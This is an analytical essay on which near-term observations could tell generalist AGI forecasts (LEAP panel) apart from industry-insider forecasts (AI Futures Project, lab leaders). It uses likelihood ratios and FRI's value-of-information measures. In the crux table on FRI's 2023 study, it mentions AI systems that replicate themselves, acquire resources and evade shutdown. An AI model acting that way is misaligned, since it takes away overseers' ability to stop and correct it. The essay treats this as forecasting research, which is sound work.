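# Near-term observations that would discriminate between generalist and insider AGI timelines

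## Who the two groups are and what each expects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Forecasts of its arrival differ by about two decades. Generalist forecasters, who have a record of accuracy on many kinds of question and no particular tie to AI, mostly expect it in the 2040s or later. Many people inside or close to the leading AI companies expect it before 2030. The next few years will therefore bring a lot of evidence about the second forecast and some about the first. How that evidence should change our views depends on who made the forecasts, what exactly they were forecasting, and why they chose their dates.

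### Superforecasters, academics and insiders

AI experts include two groups that expect AGI at very different dates, so it is inaccurate to describe this dispute, as people often do, as one between AI experts and outsiders.

Superforecasters have placed near the top of large forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that settle fairly soon. Academic AI experts publish research on AI and usually have no forecasting record. Insiders are the leaders and researchers of frontier AI companies (the few firms that build the most capable models) and forecasters close to them who share their view of how AI progresses. The best known of these forecasters, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, belong to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a dated scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They thought 2027 was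 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The academics' dates are much closer to the superforecasters' than to the insiders'. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers when AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans. The median answer was a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The same researchers gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. That is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of AI doing every task by 2047, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. The low figure for AI research still matters because the insiders' forecast depends on AI doing that job soon.

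Forecasting skill does not cleanly separate the two groups either. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A few months later Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably explains some of the difference. The rest could come from Samotsvety's greater knowledge of AI or from selection, since people who already think AI is important are more likely to study it. One of Samotsvety's leaders, Eli Lifland, has the record of a top generalist but uses an insider's model of AI progress. He now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo and colleagues note that he ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

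### What the LEAP panel expects

The best current record of generalist opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). It covers experts, superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) groups computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. The panel also includes industry leaders, so a few of LEAP's experts may well be insiders.

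FRI ran the eighth wave from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and published the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For this wave AGI meant a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
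- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

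These years are easy to misread. They are conditional medians: they leave out the 20% of cases in which the panel never agrees this century, and so they come earlier than the year by which panelists think AGI more likely than not. The correction is simple:

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before 2100})$$

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. For the experts, that is halfway between their 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065, so their unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. If the superforecasters' answers are spread out in the same way, their median falls in the mid-2050s. The same arithmetic gives the experts about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Spreading that 20% evenly over the years from mid-2026 puts roughly 5% before 2030. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from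 separate questions as if one person had given them.

The wording also means that panelists are, strictly, forecasting what the panel will agree on, and agreement may come some years after the event. FRI revised both its launch report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after a critic showed that it had misreported a similarly framed question.

FRI also asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards rank at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%. Superforecasters gave almost the same probabilities, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

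The experts see about a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The gap is partly because the impact figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. But some panelists probably also think that AI well short of AGI could remake society, so their late AGI dates don't mean they expect little change before then.

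### What insiders expect

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones on the way to AGI and beyond. An AI company has an Automated Coder (AC) when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

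In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that SAR will likely arrive during 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. A report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models, changed their forecasts more than anything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger close to the group who covers the field weekly, is less confident and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028, even if nobody slows development down.

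Company leaders give less precise dates for less precisely defined targets. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In its 2025 advice to the White House, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, Anthropic described this as intellect matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* adds that it would run as millions of copies, each able to work alone on tasks of hours, days or weeks, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In his latest forecast, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws (the regular gains in ability from more computing power) hold for "a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028.

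Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis became the lab's chair in August, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running it, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

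According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI's leaders aim to have a system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and an autonomous researcher by early 2028. These are goals, which are not quite forecasts, and the second resembles SAR more than AGI.

Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. TED-AI requires more ability than LEAP's AGI, since beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks. But LEAP's AGI must also be on sale, affordable and recognized by a panel, and a company might use TED-AI internally for a while before any of that held. That delay could account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for twenty. The LEAP answers are also six months older than the AI Futures forecast, and the METR report came out in between. But in August Kokotajlo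 already gave even odds of SAR before 2029, so the gap was wide before the report appeared.

Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but in September 2026 Amodei himself called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. If companies or governments did slow down and 2027 passed without SAR, that would be only weak evidence against the insiders' model.

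### The two models of progress

Insiders mostly base their timelines on research automation. They expect AI to take over coding at AI companies first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this shift at the company, where staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 handed whole files to coding agents. Insiders expect AI to take over research next, which also requires "research taste", the judgment to pick experiments worth running. Better AI would then speed up the research that improves it, and SAR would soon build a system that can do the rest of non-physical work. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic today, which means a year's progress at the old pace takes about seven months.

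The feedback loop affects the SAR date less than one might expect. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speedup from automation, and still got July or September 2027. Their full model, which includes the loop, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched today's speedup, and part of that difference comes from a higher starting level of research taste. A skeptic who rejects the loop therefore still has to explain why the recent pace will not last. The loop matters much more after SAR, in the step from a system that is superhuman at AI research to one that can also do the work of lawyers and accountants. The forecast for that step looks more fragile, since evidence from inside an AI company bears on it only indirectly.

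The rival model is slow diffusion, in which a technology takes a long time to spread through firms and the economy after its invention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat capability, usable products, adoption and economic change as separate steps, each with its own delay, so faster progress in capability does not shorten the later steps. First, a lab shows that an AI model can do something. Developers then have to make it reliable enough for real work, which takes a long time where mistakes have serious consequences. People have to learn the product, and in fields like medicine regulators have to allow it. The large economic gains come last, when firms reorganize around the technology. The standard precedent is the electric motor, which did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned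 their plants around it, decades after it went on sale.

This model explains slow growth in economic statistics better than it explains a late AGI date. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and able to do the work, but doesn't require anyone to have bought it. Slow diffusion delays AGI in that sense only if capability depends on deployment, for instance because a system can learn a job's unwritten rules only by working with real colleagues and customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue something close to this. In their example, developers of self-driving cars needed experience on the road to make the cars reliable, and safety limited how fast they could gather it.

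Few people hold either model in its pure form. Amodei, a clear insider, grants that physical bottlenecks will hold back even superintelligent AI. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, quotes his line that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The researchers in the 2023 survey, for their part, accepted the feedback loop but expected it to come late. 80,000 Hours reports that they thought an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not once AI could do every task.

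The superforecasters' answers are the strangest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the same LEAP wave, their median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Yet they put AGI in 2047, whereas anyone who reasons from research automation would expect it within a few years of that milestone. Perhaps they never compared the two answers, or perhaps they think skill at software is weak evidence of skill in other occupations, and LEAP's definition of AGI does require skill in all of them.

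## How to measure what an observation should change

An impressive AI result supports the people who expect AGI soon only if they thought it more likely than their opponents did. Superforecasters and insiders both expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks soon, so superforecasters can reasonably keep their late AGI date if that milestone arrives on time. The milestone could therefore be nearly useless for deciding who is right about AGI, even if it transforms the software industry.

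### Likelihood ratios and odds

The first step is to specify a result and a deadline that a stranger could check. "AI research will speed up dramatically" is too vague, because both sides could later claim to have been right. A usable version might be that, by December 31, 2028, an independent evaluator reports that an AI agent has carried out a month-long research project without human help.

The next step is to write down how probable the event is on each view, before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has an 80% chance on the fast view, in which research automation brings AGI by about 2030, and a 30% chance on the slow view, which puts AGI in the 2040s or later. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the actual outcome on one view divided by its probability on the other. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the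 fast view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.20/0.70, or 3.5 to 1 in favor of the slow view.

Then multiply the odds you started with by the ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid E)}{P(\text{slow}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{fast})}{P(\text{slow})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{fast})}{P(E\mid\text{slow})}$$

E is the observed outcome. Odds of 1:9 mean a probability of one in ten. The table gives the resulting probability that the fast view is right.

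| Starting odds, fast to slow | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (50%) | 73% | 22% |
| 1:9 (10%) | 23% | 3% |

A reader who initially gives the fast view a 10% chance can reasonably still think the slow view more likely after one result that favors the fast view. Three such results would raise her estimate to 68%, but only if they were independent, and results in AI seldom are.

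When both views give an event the same probability, whether 90% or 5%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the event doesn't change the odds between them. If both thought the event unlikely, it should still make people wonder whether both are wrong, since the ratio compares only these two views and a third may be true. When the probabilities differ slightly, the less expected outcome can still provide some evidence. If the fast view gives success a 95% probability and the slow view gives it 90%, success barely changes the odds, but failure favors the slow view by 2 to 1.

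The method's weak point is its probabilities. Insiders have published dates for their milestones, but slow diffusion is mainly a theory of how technology spreads, and it takes extra assumptions to derive a 30% chance of success on a month-long project inside a lab. Researchers who test rival theories of consciousness have the same trouble. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that a theory may need auxiliary hypotheses before it yields any prediction about an experiment designed mainly for a rival, and that confidence in such a prediction is then low. If the slow view's 30% should have been 60%, the ratio for success falls from 2.7 to 1.3, so it is worth running the calculation with several values.

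A reader can't expect new evidence to shift her confidence in a particular direction on average. The reader at 10% gives the event a 35% chance overall (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30%). She therefore has a 35% chance of rising to 23% and a 65% chance of falling to 3%. The fall is more likely but smaller, so the average is still 10%. The average matches the starting point whatever numbers she uses. If she expected next year's results to make her more confident in the fast view on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident today.

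The same arithmetic limits how often large changes of mind can happen. Someone who gives a claim probability *p* cannot coherently expect more than a *p/q* chance of ever raising that probability to *q*. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 5% chance of AGI before 2030, so the experts should expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 50%.

People can, however, expect *others* to change their estimates. Someone certain of the fast view gives the event an 80% chance, so they expect the reader to move from 10% to about 19% on average.

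### A change of view and a change of date

An observation can change someone's forecast of when AGI will arrive without helping to decide whether the generalist or insider view is right. It can also change their confidence in each view a lot while moving their median date only slightly.

Suppose the slow view matches the spread of the LEAP experts' answers, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 50% by 2050, and the fast view puts AGI well before 2039. The earlier reader, who gives the fast view a 10% chance, then has an overall median of late 2047. If the event happens, her confidence in the fast view more than doubles, but her median moves only to about 2043. Anyone who followed only her published median would see a shift of four years and could easily miss that her probability of AGI by 2030 had roughly doubled.

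Forecasters can also change their dates without changing their view of how AGI will arrive. METR's report on Anthropic moved the AI Futures Project's dates mostly by helping people who already believed in research automation estimate how far along Anthropic was. Whether it should persuade a skeptic depends on how likely the skeptic would have thought such a report was. Similarly, a superforecaster could move her date from 2047 to 2044 because AI is slightly ahead of where she expected it to be, without giving research automation any more credence. Changes in group medians between surveys are therefore a poor guide to which side is winning the argument.

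### Scoring a question before its answer arrives

To choose which results to watch, a reader needs to estimate in advance how useful each will be. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, FRI, March 2024) uses two measures for this. Both involve an ultimate question U, the larger matter in dispute, and a possible crux C, a nearer-term question whose answer might change someone's forecast of U.

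Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer to C:

$$\text{VOI}=P(C)\,K\big(P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\lnot C)\,K\big(P(U|\lnot C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

$$K(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Forecasters often score themselves by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and K is how much a person should expect that score to improve if they replace *q* with *p* and *p* is right. FRI then divides VOI by its largest possible value for that person, which is the value of learning U itself. Without this step, people who are already nearly certain would seem to learn nothing from any question.

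As an example, let U be "the fast view is right", and suppose the reader still gives it a 10% probability. K is 0.030 if the event happens and 0.015 if it doesn't. Weighting these values by the probabilities of the two outcomes, 35% and 65%, gives a VOI of 0.021. Learning for certain whether U is true would have a VOI of 0.141, so the question provides about 15% of the maximum.

That is a lot by the standards of this research. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a relatively valuable question with a forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%. She would raise that to 28% if AI showed by 2030 that it could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, which she thinks is 35% likely, and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The question's VOI for her is 0.0045, or 2.1% of the maximum.

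Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer. If their probabilities for U are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

$$G=K(a\,\|\,b)+K(b\,\|\,a)$$

and

$$\text{VOD}=G_{\text{now}}-\big[w\,G_{C}+(1-w)\,G_{\lnot C}\big]$$

The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more.

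The reader at 50% and the reader at 10% start with a disagreement of 0.382. If both accept the figures of 80% and 30%, they give the event probabilities of 55% and 35%, which makes *w* about 45%. If the event happens, they move to 73% and 23%, and their disagreement *rises* to 0.476. If it doesn't, they move to 22% and 3%, and their disagreement falls to 0.183. The weighted average is 0.314, so VOD is 0.068, about 18% of the initial disagreement. An observation can therefore reduce disagreement on average even when one of its possible outcomes would increase it.

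### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

FRI developed these measures because argument alone had not worked. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much.

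So in April and May 2023 FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were skeptics who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a forum and met in one-on-one calls, where each person had to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

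The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed to even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring.

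Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. For the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the share of disagreement that learning the answer should remove for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

| Possible crux (by 2030 unless stated) | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Disagreement removed |
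|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% | 1.6% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% | −1.0% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 10% | 20% | −1.6% |
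| World output in some year by 2070 is 15% above its previous peak | 43% | 2% | −5.3% |

The question about replication and shutdown was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, and it produced the study's headline figure of about 5%. In the pair behind that figure, Blake, a skeptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so their gap would grow from about 23 percentage points to 30. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19. The 5% is on the logarithmic scale of VOD. In percentage points, the expected narrowing is only about one point, and it comes entirely from the case in which evaluators don't find the abilities.

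Near-term economic effects and many capability measures did worse. Faster US growth had no value of information for the median person on either side. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and many thought 4% growth unremarkable by past standards. The two groups had similar expectations for AI in software, while the skeptics were more optimistic about AI in mathematics. Neither result would have distinguished the groups or changed the skeptics' estimate of catastrophe risk by much.

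The question about 15% growth was the most valuable of all for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but it had almost no value for the skeptics. Changing the threshold of an economic indicator can therefore make it important where it was useless before, at least for one side.

Each group's most valuable question with a 2030 date was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics would watch superforecasters, and the concerned group would watch prominent alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Watching these people is sensible if they will have seen new evidence by 2030, but it doesn't identify that evidence or give an outsider a reason to trust one set of peers over the other.

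The groups also disagreed about how much the skeptics were likely to learn. FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each event, while keeping the skeptics' conditional forecasts the same. For the question about replication and shutdown, the median VOI was roughly 120 times as high as with the skeptics' own probabilities, because the concerned group thought an outcome that would surprise the skeptics was far more likely.

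FRI's researchers later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). This sort of stubbornness also occurs outside arguments about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% of the answers reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% amounted to "it's complicated".

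The study's main limitation here is that it was about catastrophe, not AGI dates. The groups hardly disagreed about whether very capable AI would exist by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance to AI that beats humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Much of their dispute was about what would happen afterwards, including how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. An AI that writes long, bug-free programs has little bearing on that dispute but is directly relevant to whether AI will soon automate AI research. A weak crux for catastrophe may well be a strong one for timelines, so the 5% figure shouldn't be carried over. The forecasts also date from spring 2023, just after GPT-4 came out.

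### Finding better questions

In FRI's other study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than the ones people already forecast. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and arranged them by date in a simple tree of conditional probabilities. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

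Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these alongside the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with a 2030 date, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

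There are reasons to discount the nine somewhat. The same eight superforecasters helped filter the 75 questions before rating those that remained, whereas the platform questions were chosen by popularity. All eight had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so they are not a second, independent group of skeptics. With only eight people, one respondent can shift an average a lot. The top question for 2030, on AI systems shutting many people out of voting, banking or housing, scored 3.6% of the maximum largely because it scored 25% for one respondent.

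Even so, the best platform question scored only 0.28%. Popularity is probably a poor way to find informative questions, because people forecast what interests them and have no particular reason to prefer events on which rival theories differ.

Economic indicators did poorly in the collaboration, but the superforecasters' second-best question for 2030 was whether revenue from deep learning (the technique behind current AI) would double every two years. The question scored 1.7% of the maximum. The superforecasters gave this growth a 33% chance, and on average it would have multiplied their estimate of extinction by 2.5. National growth figures mix AI with the rest of the economy, and AI revenue is much closer to what is in dispute.

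### Would a decisive question already have settled the dispute?

In its summary of the collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a reason to expect weak cruxes. If people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed "they would already disagree less". If that were right, a search for observations that separate generalists from insiders would be unlikely to succeed.

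It is logically wrong, and a footnote in the full report gives a counterexample. Alice puts AI-caused extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree about extinction because they disagree about growth, to which Alice gives a 1% chance and Bob gives 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove about 99% of their disagreement, by FRI's own measure. But the question hasn't brought them any closer so far, because neither of them knows yet what will happen by 2030.

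A theorem of Robert Aumann's does not support the remark, because it gives no special reason to doubt that strong cruxes exist. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes it, rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical priors and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current probabilities. This would rule out *every* persistent disagreement, including the one about extinction. The same paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

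The remark is more plausible as a rule of thumb about evidence that already exists. If last year's data could have settled the question, informed people would probably have used it. Long discussion should also reveal some cruxes like Alice and Bob's and shift the argument to the nearer question, where evidence arrives sooner.

A strong crux requires two people who disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about what it would mean. The groups in the 2023 study disagreed about both. The concerned group put the chance that evaluators would find dangerous abilities at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 1%. If evaluators did find them, the median concerned participant would still have put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the median skeptic at only 1%.

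The dispute over AGI dates could be closer to Alice and Bob's. If generalists agree that a Superhuman AI Researcher would bring AGI within a few years, but doubt that anyone will build one as soon as insiders expect, then its arrival would settle most of the dispute. It would settle much less if they think other occupations would still take decades to automate. We can't tell which view generalists hold from their medians on separate questions, but we could if they forecast the AGI date on the assumption that a Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027.

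## Which view could be shown wrong before 2030

Both views could be shown wrong before 2030, so the common complaint that only the insiders' view can be is half right. If 2029 ends without AGI, the insiders' dates will have been wrong, while a generalist median in the 2040s will look about as good as it does now. Generalists could be shown more badly wrong than insiders before 2030, but their date can be shown wrong by then only if AGI arrives.

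### Arrival and non-arrival

The AI Futures forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. This example uses 50%, the middle of that range, for the insider view and 3% for the generalist view. The 3% is illustrative, but it fits the rough 5% that the LEAP experts' answers imply for AGI before 2030. If TED-AI arrives before 2028, the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.03, or about 17 to 1 in favor of the insider view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.97/0.50, or about 2 to 1 in favor of the generalist view. A reader who starts at even odds would end up with 94% confidence in the insider view if TED-AI arrives by then, and 34% if it doesn't.

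The 17 to 1 ratio is much less reliable than the 2 to 1 ratio because it depends heavily on the generalist's small probability. It would be 50 to 1 if she had said 1% and about 8 to 1 if she had said 6%. The 2 to 1 ratio for non-arrival hardly depends on her number. Even if she thought TED-AI impossible, non-arrival would favor her view by only 2 to 1, because an insider who says 50% already gives non-arrival a 50% chance.

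The insider's view is at greater risk of being shown wrong by the end of 2029. This assumes that if TED-AI hasn't arrived by 2028, he gives it a 60% chance over the following two years, which brings his total probability by the end of 2029 to 80%, and that the generalist's figure rises to 5%. The table also includes a "broad insider", who expects AGI fairly soon but spreads his probability over more years.

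| Forecast for TED-AI | Generalist | If it arrives, favors insider by | If it does not, favors generalist by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, before 2028: 50% | 3% | 17 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Insider, before 2030: 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Broad insider, before 2028: 20% | 3% | 7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Broad insider, before 2030: 45% | 5% | 9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

A single year without AGI is weak evidence against the broad insider forecast and even weaker evidence against the generalist one. The LEAP experts put about 20 points of probability between 2039 and 2050, which is under two points a year. If a rival forecast had ruled out AGI this century, each year of the 2040s without AGI would improve its odds against the experts' forecast by only 2 or 3%. If there were no AGI by 2050, the rival's odds would have improved by a factor of only 1.7 in total, since the experts gave that outcome a 60%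 chance. An early arrival of AGI could therefore show that the generalist forecast was much too late, but nobody will be able to show for decades that it was too early.

### What a risky prediction earns

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory earns support only from predictions that could easily have failed. His favorite example was Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers tested during the 1919 eclipse. His contrasting example was psychoanalysis, whose followers could explain any behavior after the fact. By this standard, an insider who predicts AGI in 2027 has risked more than a generalist who predicts it in the 2040s, and deserves more credit if the prediction comes true.

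The Bayesian version says how much more:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(H)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E)}$$

A reader who thinks the insider and generalist views are equally likely gives TED-AI about a 27% chance of arriving before 2028. If it does, her confidence in the insider view is multiplied by 1.9. A reader who gives the insider view only a 10% chance of being right puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at about 8%, and its arrival by then would multiply her confidence by 6.5.

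A bold prediction gains more credibility if it succeeds, but it is also more likely to fail, so boldness does not make it more credible before it is tested. The generalists' date is hard to test soon, but this does not show that they are wrong. AGI may be decades away, and if so there is no quick way to confirm it.

### How each side can avoid losing

An insider whose predicted date for AGI passes can name a later one. The forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes this objection from the skeptics' side. It predicts that believers in short timelines will say existing models need only some straightforward "unhobbling" (removing the limits that keep them from using their full ability). They could then say that companies left the models hobbled on purpose, for safety.

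The remedy is to score the insider on the probability he published before the deadline, whatever he says afterwards. But that score applies to his dated forecast, and the research-automation model behind it may deserve a smaller penalty. Suppose half the people who hold that model give TED-AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2030 and the other half give it 20%. The average is then 50%, so if TED-AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, the evidence against the model is 1.9 to 1, compared with 4.8 to 1 against a forecast of 80%.

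Generalists can avoid being shown wrong in a different way, by accepting rapid progress without changing their date for AGI, as the LEAP superforecasters do. Whenever AI masters a skill, a generalist can reply that the remaining skills are the hard ones. She may be right every time, but if her view fits any amount of progress short of AGI, slow progress doesn't support it either. She could fix this by saying where she expects AI to stall and for how long.

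The two sides could also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Mowshowitz lists several milestones that people call "timelines", including a system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world and the point at which humans drop out of AI research. These could be years apart. Suppose the public would recognize a real arrival 80% of the time and would wrongly declare one 10% of the time when AGI had not arrived. A declaration before 2028 would then favor the insider by only 3.7 to 1, down from 17 to 1, while the lack of one would favor the generalist by 1.6 to 1, down from 1.9 to 1. Vague definitions mostly weaken the evidence for the insider view, because a false alarm is more likely than a real arrival on the generalist's view.

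### Intermediate predictions

Milestones on the way to AGI test the two views more evenly. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the insider gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and the generalist gives it 15%. Arrival would favor the insider by 5 to 1 and non-arrival would favor the generalist by 3.4 to 1, so either outcome would provide evidence of roughly similar strength.

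Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project extended the recent pace of progress in a straight line. They also extrapolated the speedups that AI company staff report in their own work, which gave SAR in mid-2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, which gave late 2027. If 2028 ends without SAR and without a deliberate slowdown, all these methods will have predicted it too early.

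One of the group's intermediate predictions has already proved too slow. Less than three months before the November update, even their most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They now think this has happened, and they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. The slow view would presumably have implied an even lower probability, so the miss can still favor the fast view. But a model this wrong in one direction could also be wrong in the other, so the miss is a reason for wider ranges as well as earlier dates.

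Some results would be hard for insiders to accommodate even if they kept moving the date:

- AI's speedup of research stays near 1.7 through 2028, although computing power keeps growing and nobody slows down.
- AI writes essentially all the code at the leading companies, and their models improve no faster than before.
- A company builds SAR, and two years later AI still can't do the work of lawyers or accountants.

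Generalists would have trouble with a different set:

- By 2028, AI carries out month-long research projects without help in several unrelated fields.
- AI does expert work in occupations where nobody has deployed it. This would contradict the argument that capability depends on deployment.
- SAR arrives before 2029, and AI's skill in other occupations then rises quickly.

Success in software alone is not on the generalists' list, because they already expect it.

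### Evidence the public cannot see

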